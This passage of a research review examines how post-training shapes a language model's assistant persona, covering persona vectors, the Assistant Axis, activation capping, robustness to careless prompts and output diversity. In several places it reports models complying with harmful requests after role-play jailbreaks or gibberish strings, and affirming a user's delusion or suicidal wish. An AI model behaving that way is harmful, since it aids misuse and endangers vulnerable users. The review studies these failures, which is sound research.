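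The evidence from Domingues and colleagues is more systematic. They gave the fine-tuned models automatically scored tests of multiple-choice knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions with checkable requirements. They also used two language models to judge whether answers to the behavioural prompts were coherent and whether they contained false claims. The table gives changes from the starting model, averaged over the thirteen datasets. The last column divides the rise in false answers by the largest rise possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% would count as 0.50.

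| Model | Ability tests (points) | Coherent answers (points) | Rise in false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | −23.0 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 | −11.1 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −26.5 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.9 | −16.7 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 | −12.9 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 | −14.2 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.3 | −0.9 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.00 |

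Six of the eight models kept nearly all their measured ability, but four of those six gave many more false or incoherent answers. Llama-3.3-70B lost less than two points on the ability tests, while its false answers rose by 41% of the largest possible increase. Narrow bad training can therefore make a model's answers much worse while leaving most of its abilities intact.

Neither character in the example explains this pattern well, because a novice and a thorough saboteur would both do badly at school mathematics. Perhaps the new character appears on open-ended prompts and not on questions in a familiar test format, but the study did not examine this. Further training of any kind can reduce a model's ability, so the bad answers may not have caused the losses in Ministral and the smallest Gemma. The study trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and averages can hide a large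 loss on one dataset. All eight models were chat models before fine-tuning, so the results do not show how a base model would respond.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) varied the share of wrong answers when fine-tuning GPT-4o on code, finance, health and law. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply when the share of correct training data went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. But they tested each model only in the field it was trained on, and their abstract and results section contradict each other about the effect of small amounts of wrong data. The study therefore adds little on whether incompetence spreads to other fields.

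### Persona vectors

At each token, every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that correspond to traits. Chen and colleagues (2025) found such directions for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts (hallucination), and named them persona vectors.

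In their method, a separate language model turns a short description of a trait into pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The trait's vector is the average activation over answers that show the trait minus the average over answers that do not. Adding the vector to a model's activations brings out the trait. Marks and colleagues stress that system prompts, examples in the context and fine-tuning data can all strengthen or weaken the same vectors. They take this as a sign that training and prompting select among characters through the same internal machinery.

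Of the three traits, only the propensity to hallucinate directly concerns accuracy. Researchers could use a hallucination vector to check whether a careless prompt moves a model toward making things up or only makes the question harder to understand.

### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector measures one trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how far a model is from its default character as a whole. They studied three open-weight chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in five steps:

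1. With help from the model Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle. They wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently.
2. Each model answered every question under every system prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A language model judged how fully each answer played the role, and they discarded answers that did not play it.
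3. They averaged the activations in a middle layer over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. They kept full and partial role-play separate, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.
4. They did the same for 1,200 answers from the model in its default character, with a neutral system prompt or none.
5. They subtracted the average of the full role-play vectors from the default vector. The result is the Assistant Axis.

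They also looked for the main directions along which the role vectors differed. The direction with the most variation closely resembled the Assistant Axis in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and ghosts, bards and tricksters were at the other. The default assistant was 3% of the way in from the evaluators' end, but near the middle of the other directions. These directions captured only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers.

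To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues pushed activations along it while the models wrote. Pushing away from the assistant made models take on assigned roles more completely. Qwen, told to be an economist, normally identified itself as a language model from Alibaba, but after the push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Extreme pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing toward the assistant made models give fewer harmful answers to prompts that used a role to get around their safety training.

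#### In base models

Lu and colleagues tested two base models, including Gemma 2 27B. They passed answers from the chat version of Gemma through the base model and repeated the analysis. The main direction had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the chat model's, where 1 means identical directions. Base Gemma therefore distinguishes these characters in much the same way when it processes text about them, but the test did not measure which character it would adopt by itself.

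In a second test, the researchers added the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the activations of the base models, to push them toward the assistant. When completing sentences such as "My job is to", the base models then described supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious ones less often. The assistant persona seems to draw on helpful human characters from pretraining, and post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

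#### Which conversations cause drift

Persona drift is movement away from the default assistant persona during a conversation. Lu and colleagues measured it only in chat models, using simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in which another language model played the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, and repeated them with three different models as the user. People checked the transcripts for naturalness.

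The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and, with some exceptions in Gemma, writing. They moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The same pattern appeared in all three models and with all three simulated users. Within these conversations, the kind of message mattered:

| Messages that kept the model near the assistant | Messages that moved it away |
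|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own nature |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe its experiences |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular author's voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosure of emotional vulnerability |

The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on the current message, and drift need not be permanent. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, which moved it far from the assistant. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to its usual range and then refused a request about fake passports in half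 of the runs. But users' messages also depend on what came before, so the statistics cannot fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation.

In another experiment, the model first answered a harmless question in an assigned role and then received a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The model also complied more often as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

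#### Limiting activations

Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent drift with a method they call activation capping. Let *h* be the activations at one layer, *v* the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and τ a chosen limit. The method replaces *h* with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of *h* along the axis. If the position is at or above τ, nothing changes. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the method adds 3 units of *v* and brings the position back to 5. It leaves all other directions unchanged. The researchers set τ near the default assistant's average position and applied the limit at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

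The method reduced harmful answers to role-based attacks by nearly 60%, though Anthropic, which employs several of the researchers, gives a figure of roughly 50% in its own summary. In individual conversations without the method, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's growing belief that they had discovered a conscious AI, and Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With it, Qwen answered more cautiously and Llama suggested that the user seek contact with other people.

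These experiments measured how models identified themselves and behaved, not how competent they were. Lu and colleagues ran four ability tests, on instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, but only to check whether capping made the models worse. It did not, and some settings improved scores slightly. The researchers never compared a model's accuracy before and after drift. Fools are among the roles furthest from the assistant in Gemma and Llama, and analysts among the nearest, so a drifted model might well be less accurate. But models stayed close to the assistant on technical questions, where accuracy is easiest to score. Settling whether drift reduces accuracy requires separate tests over many turns.

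### Evidence that fits less well

Marks and colleagues discuss several behaviours that seem unlike those of any human character. Models capable of advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model confirmed the sum in its written reasoning, but began its reply by calling it incorrect and then reversed itself. Researchers have also found near-gibberish strings that cause models to comply with harmful requests, although no ordinary character would find them persuasive.

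The paper attributes these cases to flaws in how the network portrays the assistant, much as an author may not know a fact that a character should know, or an actor given contradictory stage directions may perform incoherently. In the arithmetic case, it suggests that the network has learned both that the assistant is knowledgeable and that it tends to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions. These explanations are plausible, but a similar one could be given for almost any failure, so such cases do little to test the theory. If the explanations are right, even an assistant with a stable, expert character may give different answers when the form of a question changes, so the theory does not guarantee consistent competence.

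Without the chat template, post-trained models often continue text much as base models do, which suggests that some of the original mixture survives. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the bare text "Please write me a poem about cats" with code from a notebook file. However, post-training also has some effect outside the assistant's replies. In one test, a user's message promised a mathematics problem if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability across many versions of the test. The chat model is therefore not a pure predictor, even when writing the user's words.

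A chat model may also contain more than one assistant. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it could portray Alice on most subjects and switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. In the second case neither character lies, but the model's competence depends on the prompt, and a user would see one assistant with a gap in its knowledge.

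The main doubt about whether this account will hold for future models concerns reinforcement learning. A network can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning from a random start, with no human characters to imitate. If post-training mainly draws out abilities learned in pretraining, the network can easily satisfy it by reusing an existing character. The evidence on whether post-training works this way is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seemed to acquire the ability to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Much heavier post-training would leave more room for new behaviour that no character from pretraining explains.

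Marks and colleagues say their account did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they call this an intuition, not a measurement. The Assistant Axis study used models that had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode turned off, so its evidence for a single, stable direction toward the assistant comes from the kind of models least likely to show the change that Marks and colleagues expect.

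## Testing base and chat models on the same careful and careless prompts

If post-training gives a model one competent character, careless wording should reduce a chat model's accuracy less than its base model's. To test this, researchers can ask both models the same questions, once carefully and once carelessly, and compare how much accuracy each loses. Most studies of prompt quality test only chat models, so they cannot make this comparison. A few have tested base and tuned versions of the same model on damaged or reworded prompts, and their results conflict.

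### An ideal version of the experiment

The questions need answers that a program can check and should range from easy to hard. Each question needs a careful version and a careless one. The careless version may have misspellings, missing punctuation and a muddled order, but it keeps every number and condition. To check that each model understands the careless version, the experimenter should separately ask the model to restate it in clean prose. If a model restates it correctly but still answers it less accurately than the careful version, misreading is an unlikely cause.

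The test should compare a base model, the instruction-tuned model made from it, and the final model after RLHF. Instruction tuning and RLHF can differ in how they affect the gap between a model's responses to careful and careless prompts, and comparing only the base and final models would not separate the two effects.

Each model should answer each question many times, because one answer is not enough to estimate how likely the model is to get the question right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew 200 samples from their model, Codex, for each of 164 programming problems. Codex had a 0.9 chance of solving one problem in a single attempt, a 0.17 chance on another and a 0.005 chance on a third. At a chance of 0.005, 200 samples contain about one success on average, which is too few to detect even a halving of that chance.

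The results also need separate figures for easy and hard questions. Suppose half of a test's questions resemble the easier question from the worked example on reweighting, and half resemble the harder one. Before tuning, pooled accuracy is 45% for careful prompts and 28.5% for careless ones, a gap of 0.72 in log-odds. Tuning with β = 3 raises these figures to 84% and 63%, a gap of 1.14. The pooled gap grows by more than half even though the gap stays at 1.19 on the easier questions and 1.69 on the harder ones. This happens because the log-odds of an average accuracy differ from the average of the log-odds.

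Very easy questions also make the log-odds gap harder to estimate precisely. With 1,000 independent answers per prompt type, the standard error of the gap is about 0.10 when the accuracies are 80% and 55%, but about 0.33 when they are 98.8% and 96.1%, because the estimate then depends on a few dozen mistakes. Testing a strong chat model therefore takes either harder questions or many more answers.

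### Template, examples and scoring

No prompt format is neutral between base and chat models. A chat template, for example, contains special tokens that mean nothing to a typical base model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, therefore gave plain prompts to the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and templated prompts to its chat version. When they asked open-ended questions such as what fascinates the model, several words about the philosophy of mind each appeared in 25% to 34% of the chat model's answers and in less than about 9% of the base model's. They acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training and the template.

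Running the chat model both with and without its template separates the two effects. Maczan (2026) did this in *As a Language Model* for eight pairs of open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts that invite a model to talk about itself. Another language model labelled the answers.

| Share of answers that | Base model, plain text | Chat model, plain text | Chat model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
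| deny or limit the model's inner life or abilities | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| claim feelings or experiences | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Of the 41-point rise in disclaimers, 24 points came from the change in the model's weights and 17 from the template. Post-training nearly tripled claims of experience, but the template then suppressed them, so a study with only the two outer columns would show a small drop. Maczan measured self-description, not accuracy, so the size of the template's effect on right answers is still unknown, but the experiment on careful and careless prompts needs the same three conditions.

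With a plain prompt, a base model may never answer the question. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, saw base models repeat the question, invent more questions or add background. A program that searches the output for an answer would mark all of these wrong. The usual remedy is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. With a system prompt and three fixed examples, base models matched or beat some chat models, including Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat, on 1,000 varied instructions.

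Those examples were polished, however, and a base model can use polish as evidence about the author. Three careful answers before a careless question could increase the weight the model gives to an expert author and hide the dependence the experiment is meant to measure. The experimenter could add a second set of examples in which careless questions receive good answers, which would work like instruction tuning inside the prompt. Any difference in results between the two sets would show how much the base model's competence depends on its examples.

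The scoring method can also favour either model. Researchers can get around the base model's rambling by ignoring its text and comparing the probabilities it gives to the answer letters. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) give the example of a yes-or-no question on which a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.01 and the letter B 0.03. They count this as 25% for A and disregard the other 96% of the probability. Using this kind of scoring, they found that instruction tuning made no substantial difference, helping some models and hurting others. Their benchmark tests whether models know population statistics, such as rates of diabetes by age, and does not vary the quality of the prompt.

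*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) shows that the scoring method can reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning makes a model more sensitive to prompt wording. Choi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to judge whether a product matched a search, then tested it with many wordings of the same instruction. Tuning appeared to make the model more sensitive to wording when it was scored on its written answers, but not when it was scored on the probabilities of the two permitted answers. Average accuracy was similar under both methods, and the models wrote a valid answer more than 99.8% of the time, so badly formatted answers cannot explain the difference.

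### Typing errors and noisy instructions

The study closest to the ideal design is by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. They tested nine base models and their instruction-tuned versions, from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, in up to twelve languages. The tasks were reading comprehension, general knowledge, school mathematics, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. A program added realistic typing errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key, to 10%, 40% or 70% of the words, but left numbers and task instructions unchanged. The prompts normally included three examples.

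The instruction-tuned models scored higher on clean questions, but at error rates of 10% and 40% they often lost at least as many points as the base models. The tuned Gemma models, for example, fell from about 48% to 33% on mathematics problems at the 40% rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves performance but not robustness.

The result counts against full context independence, since the tuned models plainly depended on the quality of the prompt. It is weaker evidence that tuning left this dependence unchanged, because the comparison is in percentage points. The Gemma models' fall is about 0.63 in log-odds, and comparing base and tuned models on that scale would require the matching base scores for each task.

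Zhao and colleagues also compared realistic errors with random ones, using one small chat model, Gemma 3 4B. On mathematics at the 70% error rate, it scored 38.8% with realistic errors and 12.0% with random ones. Realistic errors are better evidence of a careless author, so they should do at least as much harm as random ones if the model loses accuracy mainly by inferring such an author. The gap suggests that much of the loss comes from words the model can no longer read. However, the gap was much smaller on reading comprehension, and the researchers did not run this comparison on a base model.

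Chat models may tolerate a moderate number of errors. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), which covers instruction-tuned models, reports that accuracy stayed flat until typing errors affected about 12% of words, then fell quickly. With an error in every word, two models lost 30.5 and 39.7 points on school mathematics. Errors typical of voice transcription reduced accuracy more than typing errors did, but only on tasks where the model had to work out an answer. Adding fillers such as "um" to clean questions reduced accuracy by 2.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5. Small effects like this one can also hide many changes in individual answers, because the same change in wording corrects some answers and makes others wrong.

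*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) gives accuracy figures for one model, Qwen 7B, that can be converted to log-odds. The table below shows the model's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, with clean and with fully noisy instructions, along with the resulting loss.

| Way of answering | Model | Clean | Fully noisy | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
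| Directly | Before tuning | 31.0% | 14.5% | 0.97 |
| Directly | After tuning | 50.5% | 43.2% | 0.29 |
| After written reasoning | Before tuning | 66.7% | 54.9% | 0.50 |
| After written reasoning | After tuning | 66.8% | 50.6% | 0.68 |

Tuning cut the dependence on clean instructions by more than two thirds when the model answered directly, but increased it when the model reasoned first. Tuning also raised accuracy on clean instructions by almost 20 points for direct answers, but barely raised it for reasoned ones. The untuned model may have struggled to give a bare answer in the right format, and noise may have made this worse. If so, the large improvement in direct answers comes mostly from fixing the format problem, and the reasoning condition is a better measure of competence.

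The researchers also tuned versions of the model on noisy instructions. With noise in 75% of the training instructions, the loss in the reasoning condition fell to 0.54, still slightly above the untuned model's 0.50. Training on noise therefore only kept the dependence from getting worse. However, heavy noise may delete information that no training can restore. The starting model is labeled "VAN.", apparently for "vanilla". Qwen 7B exists in both base and chat versions, so the starting model may not be a true base model.

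### Rewording the prompt

Careless writing is one of several ways in which two prompts with the same meaning can differ. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, compared four base models with their chat versions on spelling errors, paraphrases and changes of layout. Let x₁ to x_N be versions of one prompt, y_j the model's answer to x_j, and L_j the number of tokens in that answer. Their index for the prompt is the average, over all pairs of different versions, of

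(1/L_j) · |ln P(y_j | x_i) − ln P(y_j | x_j)|.

The index measures how much an answer's probability changes between the prompt that produced it and another version of that prompt. A value of 0.08 means the probability of a typical token changes by a factor of about 1.08, and 0.5 means a factor of about 1.65. The table gives the index for each base model and its chat version, on multiple-choice questions and open-ended requests.

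| Model (base → chat) | Multiple choice, spelling errors | Multiple choice, paraphrases | Open-ended, spelling errors | Open-ended, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.083 → 0.082 | 0.160 → 0.135 | 0.146 → 0.246 | 0.252 → 0.660 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.086 → 0.087 | 0.110 → 0.134 | 0.123 → 0.184 | 0.249 → 0.413 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.065 → 0.105 | 0.108 → 0.126 | 0.180 → 0.195 | 0.242 → 0.296 |
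| OLMo 7B | 0.197 → 0.527 | 0.189 → 0.831 | 0.355 → 0.646 | 0.281 → 0.633 |

The chat version was more sensitive in 14 of the 16 comparisons, although a few differences were negligible and the index varied widely from question to question. Chat models were mostly less sensitive than base models to changes of layout, including three of the four on multiple choice.

The index ignores whether an answer is right, so these figures do not show that the chat models became less competent. Post-training tends to concentrate probability on a few wordings, which can raise the index by itself. Suppose a base model gives a correct sentence a probability of 0.5 after one version of a prompt and 0.4 after another. The log-probability changes by 0.22. A chat model might give one correct sentence 0.95 after the first version and 0.05 after the second, where it prefers a different correct sentence. Its log-probability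 changes by 2.94, but the user gets a right answer both times. The chat models look worst in the open-ended column, where many wordings are acceptable.

This measure also depends on whether the prompt includes examples. Without examples, the base and chat versions of Llama 2 were equally sensitive to spelling errors on multiple-choice questions, at about 0.08. One example lowered the figure to 0.026 for the base model but only to 0.048 for the chat model, which made the chat model appear almost twice as sensitive. Two studies of the same pair of models could therefore reach different conclusions if only one of them gave the base model examples.

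Chatterjee and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF. They tuned the base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on FLAN, a large collection of tasks in varied formats, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Llama 2's sensitivity to the layout of multiple-choice questions fell from 1.12 to 0.229, compared with 0.809 for the ordinary chat model, but its sensitivity to spelling errors rose from 0.083 to 0.113. The researchers suggest that FLAN's many multiple-choice questions and templates explain the improvement. We would expect this pattern from the instruction-tuning loss.

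*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) used the same index and also found that conventional instruction tuning does not reliably reduce sensitivity. Conventionally tuned models had the lowest sensitivity in only one of 15 combinations of model and data, and were often more sensitive than their base models. Llama 3 8B became more sensitive after tuning with every dataset. Giving less weight to the answer tokens in the training loss consistently reduced sensitivity.

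Choi found larger benefits in a narrower setting. He trained models with a single fixed instruction to decide whether a passage answers a search query, then measured how much their scores varied across paraphrases of that instruction. Tuning reduced the variation by 54% to 71% in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model started with much less variation, and its change was too small to distinguish from zero. The direction of that change depended partly on which instruction Choi had used in training. These reductions probably overstate what general post-training achieves, because a model trained on one task can ignore instructions that always ask for the same thing, while an assistant has to follow different ones.

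### Completing buggy code

It is easier to see a base model match the quality of its prompt in code, because tests can check whether a program works. Chen and colleagues built Codex by training GPT models further on public Python code. It learned to continue code, not to follow requests, so it counts here as a base model. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code than smaller ones after both clean prompts and prompts with subtle bugs, but the gap in correctness between the two kinds of prompt widened with size.

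*Inverse Scaling* attributes the gap to the training text, in which buggy code tends to precede more buggy code. A larger model predicts that pattern better, and it also writes better code after a clean prompt, so its performance has further to fall. This is the mixture formula applied to programmers, though part of the widening with model size may come from measuring the gap in percentage points rather than log-odds. Even so, the experiment shows that a model that can write a correct function may write a worse one because of what precedes it.

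Later studies changed the design in ways that make the cause harder to identify. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the bug inside the unfinished function that the model had to complete. Two families of code models, CodeGen and InCoder, often failed. A competent programmer who trusts the existing lines can fail the same way, so the models may have failed without inferring anything about the code's author. The researchers tried deleting the partial code before completion, rewriting it first, and completing it and then rewriting the result. All three beat simple completion on buggy code, but they could make results worse when the original code had no bug.

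Zhang, Li and Liu (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested how models complete bug-prone code. The models were about as likely to write buggy code as correct code there, and much less likely to write correct code than in normal passages. Bug-prone passages may be harder to write, for people as well as for models, so this result also doesn't separate the effect of prompt quality from the effect of difficulty.

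*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compares instruction-tuned code models with their base versions on clean code. It reports that, with two exceptions, the tuned models did worse at filling a gap in the middle of a program, though the size of the loss varied widely between model families. They generally did better when plain-language comments described what the code should do. The gap-filling format favours the base models, because it resembles the text prediction they learned, while tuning moved the other models towards following written requests. A chat model that did badly after buggy code might therefore be bad at continuing code of any kind.

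None of these studies tests both the base and chat versions of one model on both clean and buggy code. A good test would put a buggy function in the same file as the function the model has to write. The bug would not affect the new function, so it would be evidence about the programmer but not the task. The chat model would see the file both as raw text to continue and in a user's message asking it to add the function. If it wrote equally good code after clean and buggy files only when they were in a user's message, the chat template would be preventing the user's bugs from affecting the assistant's reply. If it did so with raw text too, post-training would have changed how the model continues code in general.

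### How many tokens post-training changes

Lin and colleagues measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of tokens. They had a chat model answer 1,000 queries, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the query and the answer so far, and recorded where it ranked the chat model's next token. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. In three pairs of models, the token fell outside the top three at only 5% to 7% of positions.

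The tokens that changed most were openings, connecting words and warnings, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". Words that carried facts usually did not change. When the chat model named the Chihuahua in its answer to a question about dogs, the base model also ranked that word first. The two models also disagreed less as the answer went on. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and that the model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

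These figures don't show how closely the base model's own answers would match the chat model's, because at each position the base model was given everything the chat model had written so far. That text included a fluent, helpful-sounding opening, which shifts weight towards the expert under the mixture formula. Writing on its own, a base model that disagrees at 22.3% of positions would depart from the chat model's text after four or five tokens on average if the disagreements were spread evenly, and sooner in practice because they cluster at the start. After a few different tokens at the beginning, the base model may write the whole answer as a different author.

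The experiment also did not vary how well the user wrote, but the method could easily extend to that. Running the same queries in careful and careless wording would give two sets of positions for each pair of models. If post-training protects the assistant's answers from careless wording, the chat model should depart from the base model more often after careless queries, and the extra departures should include words that carry facts. If the extra departures were all in openings and courtesies, the chat model would only be more polite. The pairs date from 2023, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable problems. That training could by now have changed many more tokens that carry reasoning.

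An older comparison of exam scores supports the view that early post-training added little knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice sections of a set of exams as 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. These scores come close to measuring each version's full competence directly, but only for one kind of prompt. Exam questions are carefully written, so the mixture formula predicts that the base model would give its expert a high weight on them. The two versions could have scored the same on these exams and still differed widely on the same questions typed in a hurry.

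## A narrower default, and what remains when a role is requested

If post-training shifts most of the probability onto one author, repeated answers to the same prompt should be more alike in a chat model than in its base model, and they are, by a wide margin. But a model with a narrow default might still write as someone else when asked, and its default author might not be competent.

### How far the default narrows

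Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared thirteen versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers published the model after each stage of post-training. The versions were the base model and three lines trained from it. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two reasoning models, then went through direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The Instruct line started from the instruction-tuned Think model and trained on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources before going through the same two later stages. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

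Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions. A separate network turned each answer into a vector representing its meaning. The researchers measured diversity as the average distance between the vectors for each prompt, so zero would mean that all 16 answers had the same content. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

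| Line | Instruction tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Both chat lines kept little more than a third of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's steep early fall in variety to its two teachers. This fits the instruction-tuning objective, since a model trained on text from two teachers should acquire the range of those two. The Instruct line is a weak test of that explanation because it began from a Think model that had already narrowed.

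The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity without a KL penalty, which seems to conflict with the idealised analysis, where one right answer eventually gets all the probability if there is no penalty. But they solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, so reinforcement learning had barely changed them on that test. In the Instruct line, the reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K.

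Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this format might itself make the answers alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block so that the models had to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems, but the final answers were no more varied, apart from small rises on stories and on one test of following instructions. They conclude that the loss of variety lies in the weights. Their test rules out the written reasoning as the cause, but not the chat template, which strongly affected the answers in Maczan's study of self-description.

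The narrowing affects content more than wording. On story prompts, the Think model's variety of phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the researchers' scale, while the distance between meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so someone reading a single story would see the improvement but not the narrowing.

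*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani et al., 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in Qwen2.5 and 1 to 70 billion in Llama 3. Each model wrote many stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, and the researchers computed the entropy of the labels, −Σ p · ln p, where p is the share of stories with a given label. The entropy for location is 0 if every story takes place in a forest, and 2.08 if the stories are spread evenly over eight places.

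Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. The researchers also asked the tuned models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one reply. Neither request closed the gap with the base models, although in Llama 3 asking for several stories stopped variety from falling as model size increased.

Springer and colleagues explain this with a formula that has the same form as the mixture over authors. They treat the probability of a story as an average over the ideas it might express, weighted by how likely the model is to choose each idea. Instruction tuning should improve how the model writes up an idea, but it also narrows the choice of ideas to those in the tuning data. To prevent this, they attached short descriptions of topic and content to the pretraining documents, so that the model learned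 to produce a description before the text. They then excluded the descriptions from the loss during instruction tuning. On the story test, this closed roughly 85% of the gap for a model with 2.5 billion parameters. Instruction tuning can therefore produce good answers without much of this narrowing, though this method requires changing pretraining as well.

### Fewer answers and better answers

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. On GSM8K, Olmo's base model was right in 56% of its attempts and Think in 93%, but every model, including the base, solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 tries. Post-training therefore made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Either a heavier weight on the expert or a general shift towards right answers would produce this result.

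Karouzos and colleagues separated real narrowing from the removal of mistakes by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of whether models follow checkable instructions, 83% of the loss of diversity remained, so most of it was narrowing among acceptable answers. The figure was 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on two sets of programming problems. The last figure may be too low, because Think's correct programs on that set had similar structures even where their measured meanings differed.

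Lake, Choi and Durrett gave a more favourable reading in 2024, arguing that a tuned model drops poor answers and merges the useful content of many base-model answers into one longer reply. Suppose someone asks how to use less energy at home. A base model might suggest insulation in one answer, a heat pump in another and shorter showers in a third, while a chat model lists all three every time. Sixteen such lists are nearly identical, so the measured diversity is low, but a user learns more from one list than from any single base answer. The merged reply also doesn't match any single author in the base model's mixture.

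Karouzos and colleagues think both readings are partly right, and that the balance depends on the task. Merging works when the points are compatible. Merging cannot explain the results on stories, since a story about one heroine in one village leaves out the other heroines. It also helps only if the list is complete, because users never see a suggestion that the chat model always omits.

Less variety makes a model more accurate only if its most common answer is right. A model that gives one answer 95% of the time scores the same on a diversity measure whether that answer is true or false. A common way to use variety is to sample many answers and take the most frequent. On GSM8K, a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24% and Think's by 0.4%, because Think's answers were nearly all the same. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite a popular misconception, voting made every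 model less accurate than taking a single answer.

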